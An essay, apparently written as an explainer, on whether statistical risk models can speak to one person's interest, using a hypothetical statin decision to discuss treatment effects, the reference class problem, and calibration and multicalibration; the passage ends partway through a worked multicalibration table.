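# Can a statistically trained system act in a particular person's interest?

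## What acting for one person requires of a model trained on many

Statistical prediction for individuals means fitting a model to the records of many people and then using it to estimate something about one person, usually someone whose record was not used in the fitting. Doctors use such models to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack, and experts in civil commitment cases use them to estimate how likely someone is to become violent. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) quotes a typical output of one program, which puts a person's chance of a violent act over the next several months at 26 per cent. In both cases, evidence about a group informs a decision about one person, and statisticians, doctors and philosophers of probability disagree about how much that evidence can establish about the person.

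Ruth, a hypothetical 62-year-old who has never had heart trouble, is deciding whether to start a statin, a daily pill that lowers cholesterol. Her doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and smoking status into PREVENT, the current American risk calculator. Its developers built and checked it on data from more than 6.5 million adults, according to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*. Suppose it gives her an 8 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the 2026 US guideline, which recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment from 5 per cent upwards.

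Anyone advising Ruth needs to know what will probably happen to her, what each option would change, and what she cares about. The calculator estimates only what will probably happen. The American Heart Association suggests that doctors phrase the result as "X out of 100 people like you", and it warns that the equations "are not intended to calculate change in risk" when a treatment alters the inputs. So Ruth's doctor cannot enter a lower cholesterol figure to calculate the benefit of the pill. That estimate has to come from elsewhere, usually from trials.

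A model has to learn what Ruth cares about from Ruth. Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, showed 304 American adults their own ten-year risk, the same risk reduced by a quarter to represent the effect of a statin, and the drug's known harms, which include diabetes and severe muscle injury. Of those with a risk of 10 per cent or more, 59 per cent wanted the drug, compared with 31 per cent of those below 5 per cent. Even at a risk of 20 per cent or more, a quarter said no. The respondents came from a paid online panel and made a hypothetical choice. The survey also excluded anyone who had taken a statin in the past three years, which probably removed many people who favour the drug. Still, misunderstanding does not seem to explain the refusals. Among respondents with a risk above 10 per cent, 27 of the 32 who got every knowledge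 question wrong wanted the statin, compared with 8 of the 14 who got every question right.

### How a model learns from many people

Risk equations and neural networks differ enormously in size but are trained in much the same way. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for physicists, describes the method. The developer collects examples that each pair a person's features (the recorded facts the model takes as input) with the outcome that followed. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the average loss over all the examples.

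Suppose five people have exactly the same recorded features, and one of them had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Because the model's inputs are the same for all five, it must give them the same prediction, p. If an event counts as 1 and no event as 0, the total squared error is (1 − p)² + 4p². This total is 1 when p is 0, 1.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.80 when p is 0.2. Its slope, 10p − 2, is zero only at p = 0.2, so no other prediction has a smaller error. The best prediction is therefore the share of the group who had an event.

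The result is general. For any guess c, the expected squared error among people with features x equals the variance of their outcomes plus the square of the gap between c and their average outcome. The guess doesn't affect the variance, so the best guess is the average, which statisticians call the conditional expectation and write E[Y | X = x]. For yes-or-no outcomes, developers more often use cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best output is again the average, which here is the probability of the event among people with those features, as Duarte and colleagues show and *cc-Shapley* (2026) restates in a short lemma. Other losses lead to other summaries of the group. Absolute error would give 0 in the group of five, which is right for four of them but useless as a measure of risk. With any of these losses, the output is still one number for everybody who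 shares the features.

One of the five people had a heart attack and the other four did not, so a prediction of p = 0.2 matches nobody's outcome. The person who had the heart attack accounts for 0.64 of the total loss of 0.80, but raising p to reduce that person's loss would increase the combined loss of the other four by more.

Real models only approximate this ideal. Few people match on every feature, so a model also relies on what it has learned from people who are only similar. The average also depends on the population that supplied the data. Physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of two kinds of particle when one kind is very rare in the experiment, and Duarte and colleagues point out that its outputs then can't be used as probabilities until someone corrects for the difference. The same problem affects a risk model used at a hospital with sicker patients than those it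 was trained on.

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), but people who agree on the arithmetic disagree about what a number like the 0.2, or Ruth's 8 per cent, describes. Dawid sorts the accounts into two kinds. "Groupist" accounts treat a probability as a feature of a collection, such as the share of its members who fall ill. "Individualist" accounts attach it to a single event, for instance as somebody's degree of belief given certain information. One of Dawid's examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. That might mean that 87 in 100 women with similar test results develop the disease, or it might express how strongly her doctors expected that she would.

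In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) interpret a prediction model's output as the probability of the event in the subgroup with the same predictor values. Someone must still choose which subgroup to use (the reference class), and a person's estimated risk changes with that choice.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

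We can know that Ruth's risk is 8 per cent without knowing how a statin would affect it. The standard way to describe a treatment's effect uses two potential outcomes, the outcome a person would have with the treatment, Y(1), and the outcome the same person would have without it, Y(0). The individual treatment effect (ITE) is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Here are the five people again, with invented values in both columns.

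| Person | Event without statin, Y(0) | Event with statin, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The bottom right-hand figure is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the mean effect among people who share the same recorded features. The average treatment effect is the mean across the whole population. In the table the CATE is −0.2, but no individual effect is −0.2, because the pill saves A from an event and does nothing for the other four. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE) Under Ignorability Assumptions* (2021) states formally that one person's effect need not equal the average for people with the same features. If E instead had a stroke with the pill and none without it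 (bleeding strokes are among the harms that Brodney and colleagues listed), the CATE would be zero, but the choice would still matter a great deal to A and E.

Nobody ever sees such a table in full, because each person lives through the decade only once, either on the pill or off it. We observe at most one column for each person, which limits what we can learn about A from even a perfect trial.

Confusing outcomes with effects changes who gets treated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two rules: treat people whose expected outcome without treatment passes some threshold, or treat people whose expected effect from treatment does. Suppose a statin lowers the risk for people like Ruth from 8 per cent to 6, and for people like her neighbour from 15 per cent to 14.5. A doctor with only one prescription would give it to the neighbour under the risk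 rule and to Ruth under the effect rule.

A worse difficulty is that an ordinary risk model estimates the outcome under whatever care people in the data happened to get, not the outcome without treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) retells the best-known case. Researchers built a model to predict death from pneumonia so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home, and it gave patients with asthma a low risk. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, which they would have lost if they had been sent home.

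The same paper works through a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11 per cent. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the figure to 8 per cent. This is probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, rather than because the drugs cause heart disease.

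PREVENT has a version of this problem. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 members of a Californian health plan who had not recently used statins at the start. Among those with a predicted ten-year risk between 7.5 and 10 per cent, the average prediction was 8.6 per cent, close to the 8.1 per cent who had an event. But the rate was 13.5 per cent among those who never filled a statin prescription during follow-up and 6.1 per cent among those who did. That gap does not measure the drug's effect, because people who start a statin differ from people who don't, and because someone who had a heart attack in the second year had only two years in which to fill a prescription, so early events are overrepresented in the "never" group. The finding does suggest that Ruth's 8 per cent averages over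 futures in which she later takes a statin and futures in which she never does, which is a problem because the number is meant to help her decide whether to take one.

The trial estimate used in this calculation is also rougher than it looks. Brodney and colleagues reduced everyone's risk by a quarter, so the "personalised" benefit shown to each respondent was a single average multiplied by that respondent's starting risk. Karungi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, pooled 17 trials and found that, for the same drop in LDL cholesterol, the proportional benefit fell from 36 per cent in trials where about 1 per cent of the placebo group had an event each year to 13 per cent where 3 per cent did. These are comparisons between trials, though, and the people in them differed in much besides risk.

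Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to build models that give the expected risk under each available option, which they call "predictions under interventions". Such models require either trial data, often from small and selected groups, or causal assumptions about ordinary records. Accuracy alone can't replace predictions of this kind. *From algorithms to action* (2022) describes a cancer model that could satisfy an official checklist and still harm patients, because it ignores that the benefit of radiotherapy depends on how fast a tumour grows.

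### Putting values on the outcomes

Suppose the 8 and the 6 per cent are right. Expected utility is the usual way to combine them with what Ruth cares about. To calculate it, we give each outcome a number for how good or bad it is for her, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add the results. Say a heart attack or stroke counts −100, and ten years of daily pills with their minor side effects count −1. Then declining the statin scores 0.08 × −100 = −8, and taking it scores 0.06 × −100 − 1 = −7, so she should take it. If the medical facts are the same but she hates taking pills and puts the burden at −3, taking it scores −9 and she should decline.

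Researchers can measure such weights. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports an experiment in which 152 patients with an irregular heartbeat and 164 physicians made trade-offs between the benefits and risks of blood thinners. The patients treated a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, and the physicians' preferences differed from theirs. But 2.6 summarizes the preferences of 152 people. A doctor who used it for the next patient would be estimating that person's values from a group's, much as a risk calculator estimates a person's outcomes from a group's.

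### Three meanings of "individualised"

Developers and doctors describe all sorts of advice as individualised or personalised, and they mean at least three different things by it.

A "personalized" estimate is usually one conditioned on more features. In the US guideline's "Calculate-Personalize-Reclassify" approach, Khan and Eaton explain, the "personalize" step means considering facts that the equations leave out, such as family history. The PREVENT risk calculator also has optional inputs that, in the American Heart Association's words, "further personalize the risk estimate". One of them is a deprivation index for the patient's zip code, which is an average over her neighbours. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) uses "individualized" in a similar way. It combines a trial's causal comparison with the detailed patient characteristics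 of a risk model to estimate a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for a narrower group.

Advice can also be individualised by drawing on the person's own past. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that recruited 200 people who had stopped a statin, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle pain. Each was to take either a statin or a dummy pill in each of six two-month periods, in random order and without knowing which, a design known as an N-of-1 trial. On average the statin made no difference to the pain. The researchers also gave participants their own results. Of the 113 who completed the trial and received them, 17 had scored at least one point worse out of ten on the statin, and nine of those 17 still planned to go back on it. The method works for muscle pain because the pain comes and goes, but Ruth could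 not use it to find out whether a statin would prevent her first heart attack.

In the most demanding sense, the claim must be true of the person's own potential outcomes, so that Ruth herself would have an event without the pill and none with it. Even a long personal record can't show this, because it averages over past periods and the decision concerns the next one. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that the individual treatment effect (ITE) is less fixed than its definition suggests. The effect on the same person can vary over time and by chance, and errors in measuring the outcome make it harder to determine.

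A model that uses more features is individualised in one sense, but it may not be in either of the other two. Suppose a scan finds calcium in the arteries of A and B and none in those of C, D and E. A model that takes the scan as input estimates the untreated risk at 0.5 for A and B and at 0 for the rest, which is an improvement. The CATE for A and B becomes −0.5. But the statin still prevents A's event and does nothing for B, and the model has no data on how either of them responds to it.

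## Choosing the group a person is compared with

The artery scan raised A's estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing anything in A's body. Both figures are correct frequencies, 0.2 for all five people and 0.5 for A and B. The reference class problem is the difficulty of deciding which group's frequency to use. A developer makes that decision when choosing a model's features, because the features determine which people get the same prediction.

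The English logician John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every person has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In one of his examples, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite advice for an Englishman with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, later named the difficulty of choosing among such classes the problem of the reference class and gave it its standard formulation.

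A puzzle about a rodeo illustrates the conflict with whole numbers. L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the setting in 1977, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a later version by Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended the rodeo, and most of them got in without paying. Alfred was the only person there who was both Canadian and a former scout, and we want the probability that he did not pay.

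| Class that includes Alfred | Members | Paid | Did not pay | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0.98 |
| Former scouts | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |

Roth and Tolbert print the example with 10 payers, which means Alfred must have paid. If he had not, nine other scouts and two other Canadians must have, which makes 11. With 20 payers, he may or may not have paid. He is then almost certainly a gatecrasher, probably not one, or very probably not one, depending on which row we read.

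### Narrow, reliable and homogeneous classes

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A good argument for narrowness is that splitting a class can't increase the expected squared error. If we predict the frequency p for everybody in a class, that error is p(1 − p). Suppose we split the class into parts, where part i contains a share wᵢ of the people and has frequency pᵢ. Predicting pᵢ for everybody in part i reduces the error by the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − p)². For the five people with the scan, the error falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Thorn's *On the preference for more specific reference classes* formally defends the same preference.

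This argument assumes that we know the frequency in each part, but in practice we estimate it from the people we have. The standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true frequency, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true frequency and n is the number of people. For a true risk of 8 per cent, that is about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 people and 2.7 points with 100. Reichenbach included the word "reliable" to stop us narrowing the class too far. The formula measures how unreliable an estimate is, but someone still has to decide how much error to accept.

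Even an agreed standard of reliability would not help with Alfred, because neither group, the scouts or the Canadians, contains the other, so there is no narrowest class with data. Reichenbach recommended collecting more data on people who belong to both groups in such cases, but there is nobody else at this rodeo to ask.

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon also required the class to be homogeneous. A class A is homogeneous for an outcome B if no further property C changes the probability, that is, if P(B | A, C) = P(B | A) for every C. Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class, so that irrelevant facts don't reduce the amount of data available. For example, if owning a blue handbag doesn't affect the risk of a heart attack, Ruth's class need not be restricted to women who own one.

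A feature can also stop being relevant once we know another. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to a Black member and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race was some evidence of who worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform and this man did not. His clothes were better evidence, and the woman could see them, but she compared him with all the Black people at the club rather than only those without uniforms.

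Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify Salmon's requirement with finite data and computation, because homogeneity concerns every possible way of dividing the class. In the group of five, only A had a heart attack, so any property that only A has, such as a birthday in March, perfectly separates the person who had one from those who didn't. To find out whether March birthdays matter in general, we need more people, and there is no end to the properties we could check next. Someone who tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about 50 to look relevant by chance. And if the present state of Ruth's body and surroundings fully determines whether she will have a heart attack, then the only truly homogeneous classes are those where everybody has one or nobody does. Her probability would be 0 or 1, and we could not tell which.

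### How quickly the classes empty

Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) ways. If the 6.5 million records behind PREVENT were spread evenly over those combinations, each combination would have about six people. If everyone in a group of six has a true risk of 8 per cent, the chance that none of them has an event is 0.92⁶, or about 61 per cent. Most such groups would therefore show a risk of zero, and most of the others would show one in six.

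Features go together, so some cells are crowded and a great many are empty. With 33 yes-or-no features there are about 8.6 billion cells, more than there are people alive. Roth and Tolbert make the same point about an imaginary life-insurance customer called Alice. Nobody else is identical to her in every way, so an insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose which differences to allow.

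Statisticians usually handle empty cells by assuming something about how features combine. For Alfred, we can assume that being a scout has nothing to do with being Canadian among people who paid, and that the same holds among people who did not pay. The overall odds that someone did not pay are 49 to 1. Among scouts they are 1 to 9, so learning that someone was a scout divides the odds by 441. Among Canadians they are 1 to 2, so learning that someone is Canadian divides the odds by 98. Dividing by both gives Alfred odds of 49/(441 × 98), or 1 to 882, so the probability that he did not pay is about 0.1 per cent.

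That is a fourth answer, lower than any in the table. It depends entirely on the assumption, and there is no second Canadian scout to test it on. If Canadian scouts tend to travel together and climb fences, the right answer could be close to 1. Risk equations commonly make a milder version of the same assumption. They add up a contribution from each feature, with extra terms for combinations that the developers thought worth including, so they can produce a number for a patient whose exact combination of features never occurred in the data.

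### Whether another theory of probability avoids the problem

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that this problem extends well beyond the view that probabilities are frequencies. He also separates two questions that are easy to confuse.

The metaphysical question is which of these numbers is Alfred's real probability. Hájek answers that Alfred has no probability of having skipped payment except relative to some condition. Textbooks usually define conditional probability from unconditional probabilities, as P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek instead takes P(A | B) as basic. On this view, Alfred's probabilities of 0.98 given attendance, 0.10 given scouting and 0.33 given Canadian nationality are three separate facts. They don't conflict, just as a passenger can have one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground.

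Hájek concedes that we still face the epistemological question of which of these facts should guide what we believe about Alfred. We can't answer it by conditioning on everything we know, because that requires the probability for Canadian scouts, which we don't have.

Hájek then goes through the main alternatives to frequentism. On the classical account, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, which depends on how we divide up the cases. On the logical account, it is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, so we have to say which evidence. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and we can attribute the same event to many set-ups, described more or less fully. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, they need no reference class, but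 then the counts at the rodeo don't limit what we may believe about Alfred. If they also require beliefs to fit the known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

So an account of probability either gives substantial guidance and faces the problem of choosing a comparison group, or avoids that problem and leaves it unclear why anyone should act on the number. This conclusion rests on a survey of existing accounts, so it can't rule out a future one that does better. But anyone who thinks that changing the definition of probability will be enough has the burden of showing it.

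Philosophers of medicine have had this argument about a number similar to Ruth's. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a decision aid for a low-risk population, in which 3 people in 100 have a heart attack over ten years without a statin and 2 in 100 with one. Advocates of evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment in systematic studies, speak of the 3 per cent as the patient's own risk. Fuller takes them to mean a propensity, which is a tendency in the patient like that of a 100-sided die with three grey faces to land on grey.

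Fuller objects to that reading. Heart attacks usually follow the rupture of a fatty plaque in an artery, and it is far from obvious that such processes involve real chance. Even if they do, some patients' propensities may be far from the average. The researchers also did not study this patient, and their work was more like counting the balls in an urn than examining a die. Fuller therefore recommends treating the 3 per cent as a credence, the degree of belief that is rational given the evidence. It is as if we had drawn a ball from an urn where 3 in 100 are grey and had not yet seen its colour. Differences between patients don't make this credence wrong, because it expresses our ignorance of where in the range the patient falls.

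Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that we can set a credence by the proportion in an urn only if that urn is all we know about. A doctor who knows that the patient also has diabetes, or is an athlete, knows of other urns with other proportions, and a rational credence has to take account of them. Consistency alone doesn't make a credence rational, since, as Devanesan notes, someone could consistently be 99 per cent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they were 1 per cent sure that it won't. So we still have to choose a class in order to decide what the credence should match. Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. We may know the effect of each from separate studies, but together the effects could add up, cancel out or cause harm. Without evidence on the interaction, he argues, there is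 no rational credence to adopt.

Devanesan seems right about the main point, and Fuller comes close to granting it when he admits, at the end of his paper, that a credence set in this way reflects a fact about the population rather than facts particular to the person. Fuller's proposal still has some value, since it stops doctors from presenting the 3 per cent as a measurement of the patient's body. Devanesan's claim about the two drugs is harder to accept as it stands, because the patient may already be taking both and the doctor has to do something. The doctor could give a range, or consider how often drugs of these kinds interact badly, though the second approach uses another reference class, made up of pairs of drugs.

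Devanesan suggests building a causal model of how the patient's circumstances produce the outcome, and using frequencies to inform it. That should help where doctors understand the mechanism well. But to learn how strongly two causes interact, researchers will often need data on people exposed to both, who tend to be scarce.

More recently, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats the whole problem as illusory. It recommends choosing a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets of people one is interested in, which means that its average prediction in each set matches the frequency there. But a method can be calibrated on scouts, Canadians and all spectators and still give Alfred any probability of not having paid, from 0 to 1. If it gives him probability a, the probabilities of the other nine scouts can add up to 1 − a, and so can those of the other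 two Canadians. The averages are then 0.10 for scouts and 0.33 for Canadians, which match the frequencies, and the probabilities of the remaining spectators can bring the overall average to 0.98.

On fairness, Hu (2024) similarly argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that because each person belongs to many groups, calibration within some of them does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. Multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration on many overlapping groups at once, reduces the freedom to choose a comparison group but generally does not remove it.

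### Choosing the class by how well it predicts

Lawyers have a practical reason to want a rule for choosing the class, because each side in a dispute can pick the one that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will propose a class with a low background risk, such as women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The company will answer that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher background risk. If the jury uses every fact about her, the class contains only her.

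Cheng proposes treating the choice as a problem of model selection. A curve with too many bends can pass close to every point in a data set and still predict new points badly, because it fits the noise. According to Cheng, a reference class that is too narrow has the same problem, while one that is too broad is like a straight line drawn through curved data. Statisticians have formulas that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use one to compare the classes the two sides propose.

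The best-known formula is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It gives each model the score 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower score is better. Suppose Ruth's father had an early heart attack, and her doctor wants to know whether to put her in a separate class for that reason. In the invented records below, the risk is 12 per cent with such a family history, 6.7 per cent without it and 8 per cent overall, and only the amount of data changes. The last column uses a stricter formula, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces 2k with k times the logarithm of the number of records.

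| Women in the records | Events with family history | Events without | Gain in fit from splitting | Ruth's risk by AIC | Ruth's risk by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 of 50 | 10 of 150 | 1.3 | 8% | 8% |
| 500 | 15 of 125 | 25 of 375 | 3.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 60 of 500 | 100 of 1,500 | 13.4 | 12% | 12% |

Splitting the class means estimating one more frequency, which adds a penalty of 2 points under AIC. The gain in fit is smaller than this penalty with 200 records but larger with 500 or more. So Ruth's risk by AIC rises from 8 to 12 per cent as the data accumulate, although neither she nor the frequencies have changed. With 500 records, the penalty under BIC is 6.2 points, which exceeds the gain in fit, so the two formulas put her in different classes even though both are respectable.

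Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better. Ruth's doctor has no opposing lawyers to narrow the choice to two classes. The formulas also score a class by how well it predicts for everybody in the records, which is reasonable for an insurer but less obviously so for Ruth.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) accepts Cheng's general approach but thinks AIC is arguably not well grounded in theory. He prefers to start by finding the features that correlate with the outcome and don't duplicate one another. The ideal class is then everyone who shares all of those features with the person. Franklin admits that the problem of choosing a class returns when this ideal class is empty or too small. He borrows the example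 of a Texan philosopher in a world where 99 per cent of Texans and 1 per cent of philosophers are millionaires. If there are no data on Texan philosophers, he considers the problem unsolved.

Some machine-learning methods now search for a reference class during training. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) describes a method that learns a separate classifier and reference class for each person who needs a prediction, so an expert doesn't have to decide in advance who counts as similar. But the person's own outcome is still unknown, so the class can be tested only by how well the classifier does on the other people in it.

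Oliver Buchholz made a bolder claim in 2023, arguing that deep neural networks can overcome some instances of the problem. He considers data with very many features per case, often more features than cases. With such data, a conventional statistician must either use all the relevant features and overfit, or drop some and accept a less homogeneous class. Large networks often seem to avoid this choice, because they can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. One explanation is that the usual training procedure favours simple solutions, giving little or no weight to features that don't help. If so, a network could use a class that is narrow, reliable and close to homogeneous. Buchholz restricts the claim to prediction and accepts that the problem persists in many other settings.

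Roth and Tolbert reject even the restricted claim. They argue that training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically, so it does not avoid the choice of a group, and cite findings that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same cases. They think data can resolve most of the disagreement between two models when that disagreement affects many people, but that it cannot solve the problem of a single person's probability.

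Who is right depends on how fully the features determine the outcome. Buchholz's main example is image recognition, where a picture usually contains enough information to say what it shows. When two models give different yes-or-no answers about a case, one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 1 per cent of pictures, they can disagree about at most 2 per cent, so it hardly matters which one we use. Heart attacks are different because people with identical records have different outcomes, and a larger network can't remove that variation. Two models that are each wrong about 20 per cent of patients could disagree about as many as 40 per cent, and their equal accuracy would give Ruth no reason to believe one over the other.

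## What a probability for one person means and how it can be tested

Suppose one model puts Ruth's ten-year risk of a heart attack at 5 per cent and an equally accurate one puts it at 12 per cent. Both figures are individual probabilities, meaning probabilities of a single outcome for one person. What happens to Ruth over the ten years will be only weak evidence of which figure was better. If she has no heart attack, that outcome favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.08, because the models gave it probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. A heart attack would favour the higher figure by a factor of 2.4. Among 1,000 women who all received the same pair of figures, we would expect about 50 heart attacks if the lower figure is right and 120 if the higher one is, so counting them would settle the question.

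Some researchers have tried to put a margin of error on one person's risk anyway. Dawid discusses critics of violence-prediction tools who imagine a card game that the player wins three times in four. They calculate that the player can expect to win between 74 and 76 per cent of 10,000 deals, but their formula gives a range from 12 to 99 per cent for a single deal. Dawid considers this a misuse of the formula, because the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100 per cent. The chance of winning that deal is still 75 per cent, which we know because we know what is in the deck, but we have no equivalent knowledge about Ruth.

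### From the group to the person, or the other way round

Dawid separates two ways of giving individual risk a meaning. One goes from group to individual, starting with observed frequencies and trying to derive a person's risk from them. We then need a reason to treat the person like the rest of the group. If probabilities are frequencies, everyone in the group has to be alike in all relevant respects, but if they are degrees of belief, a weaker condition called exchangeability is enough. It holds when we have no information that distinguishes the people in the group, so shuffling them would not change our probabilities.

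This leaves the choice of group open, as it was for Alfred. Suppose Karl, a student in one of Dawid's examples, fails 10 per cent of his exams, while 40 per cent of students fail statistics. Either figure could be his risk of failing statistics. We might hope to get a better estimate by letting Karl retake the same exam endlessly and recording how often he fails.

But if every failure damages Karl's confidence and every pass improves it, his attempts affect his later chances. Dawid compares this to an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. Each time we draw a ball, we put it back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on luck in the early draws, even though the chance of red on the first draw was one half. So even an unlimited record of Karl's own attempts might not give us the risk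 he faced at the first one.

The other direction goes from individual to group. We start with a forecast for each person, from any source, and check whether the forecasts match how often the outcome occurs in groups. The test compares forecasts with outcomes, so we don't have to assume that each person has a true probability.

Outcomes could not reveal such probabilities in any case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows this with an example about rain. In one world, the chance of rain is one half every day. In another, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's probability is either 0 or 1. Over ten days, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days has a 1/1,024 chance of occurring in either world. The two worlds match in this way over any number of days, so we cannot work out which one we live in from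 a weather record, however long.

The data can still show that one forecaster is better than another. Someone who always says 50 per cent has an average squared error (also called the Brier score) of 0.25, while someone who had seen the list of rainy days would have an error of 0. If we met a forecaster whose error was reliably below 0.25 on new days, we would have to give up our own forecasts of 50 per cent.

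### What calibration can miss

Forecasts are calibrated when the average prediction in a set of cases matches the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Dawid requires this because forecasters who believe their own numbers must also be practically certain that those numbers will be calibrated in the long run. A clear failure of calibration therefore discredits the forecasts.

Passing a calibration test proves much less. Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster who ignores the weather says 50 per cent every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall. They also pass a stricter test, which checks days with the same forecast as a group, because every day has the same forecast. A forecaster who says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right passes both tests too. We can tell the two apart by checking the odd-numbered days separately, because the first forecaster still says 50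 per cent on those days, when it either always rains or never does.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for that community, but they can hurt members who are well able to repay, because those members get the same low score as everyone else.

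Dawid's strictest test requires calibration on every subset we could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must converge as the sequence continues. Dawid calls this result remarkable because it seems to recover individual probabilities from group frequencies alone.

But this holds only in the limit. We could change the forecasts for any finite number of people, Ruth included, and still pass. No forecasting system is guaranteed to pass whatever happens, and the forecasts that do pass depend on the information used. Someone who also knew the wind speed would give different chances of rain and could pass a test of the same kind. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains "subtle and elusive", and says in a footnote that objective individual risks do not exist. He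 advises judging forecasters by their record. He also accepts that using fewer facts about each person can be worthwhile, since forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are easier to get right and to check.

### Correcting many groups at once

Multicalibration, or approximate calibration on many overlapping groups at once, is a version of Dawid's test for limited data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain which groups to include by imagining an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The developer may have been careless, or the group may have been lucky. They would hold the developer responsible only for groups that a reasonably simple calculation could have picked out from the data beforehand, such as those defined by any combination of four features.

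The algorithm looks for a group in which the average prediction is wrong, corrects the predictions for that group, and repeats. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 women a risk of 6 per cent, and that 200 of them smoke, 200 have diabetes and 50 are in both groups. The algorithm stops when the average prediction is within one percentage point of the observed rate in each group and overall.

| Stage | Smokers | Women with diabetes | All women | Average squared error |
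|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share with an event | 14% | 14% | 8.5% | |
| Average prediction at the start | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.07840 |
| After adding 8 points for smokers | 14% | 8% | 7.6% | 0.07712 |
| After adding 6 points for diabetes | 15.5% | 14% | 8.8% | 0.07640 |
| After subtracting 1.5 points for smokers | 14% | 13.6% | 8.5% | 0.07636 |

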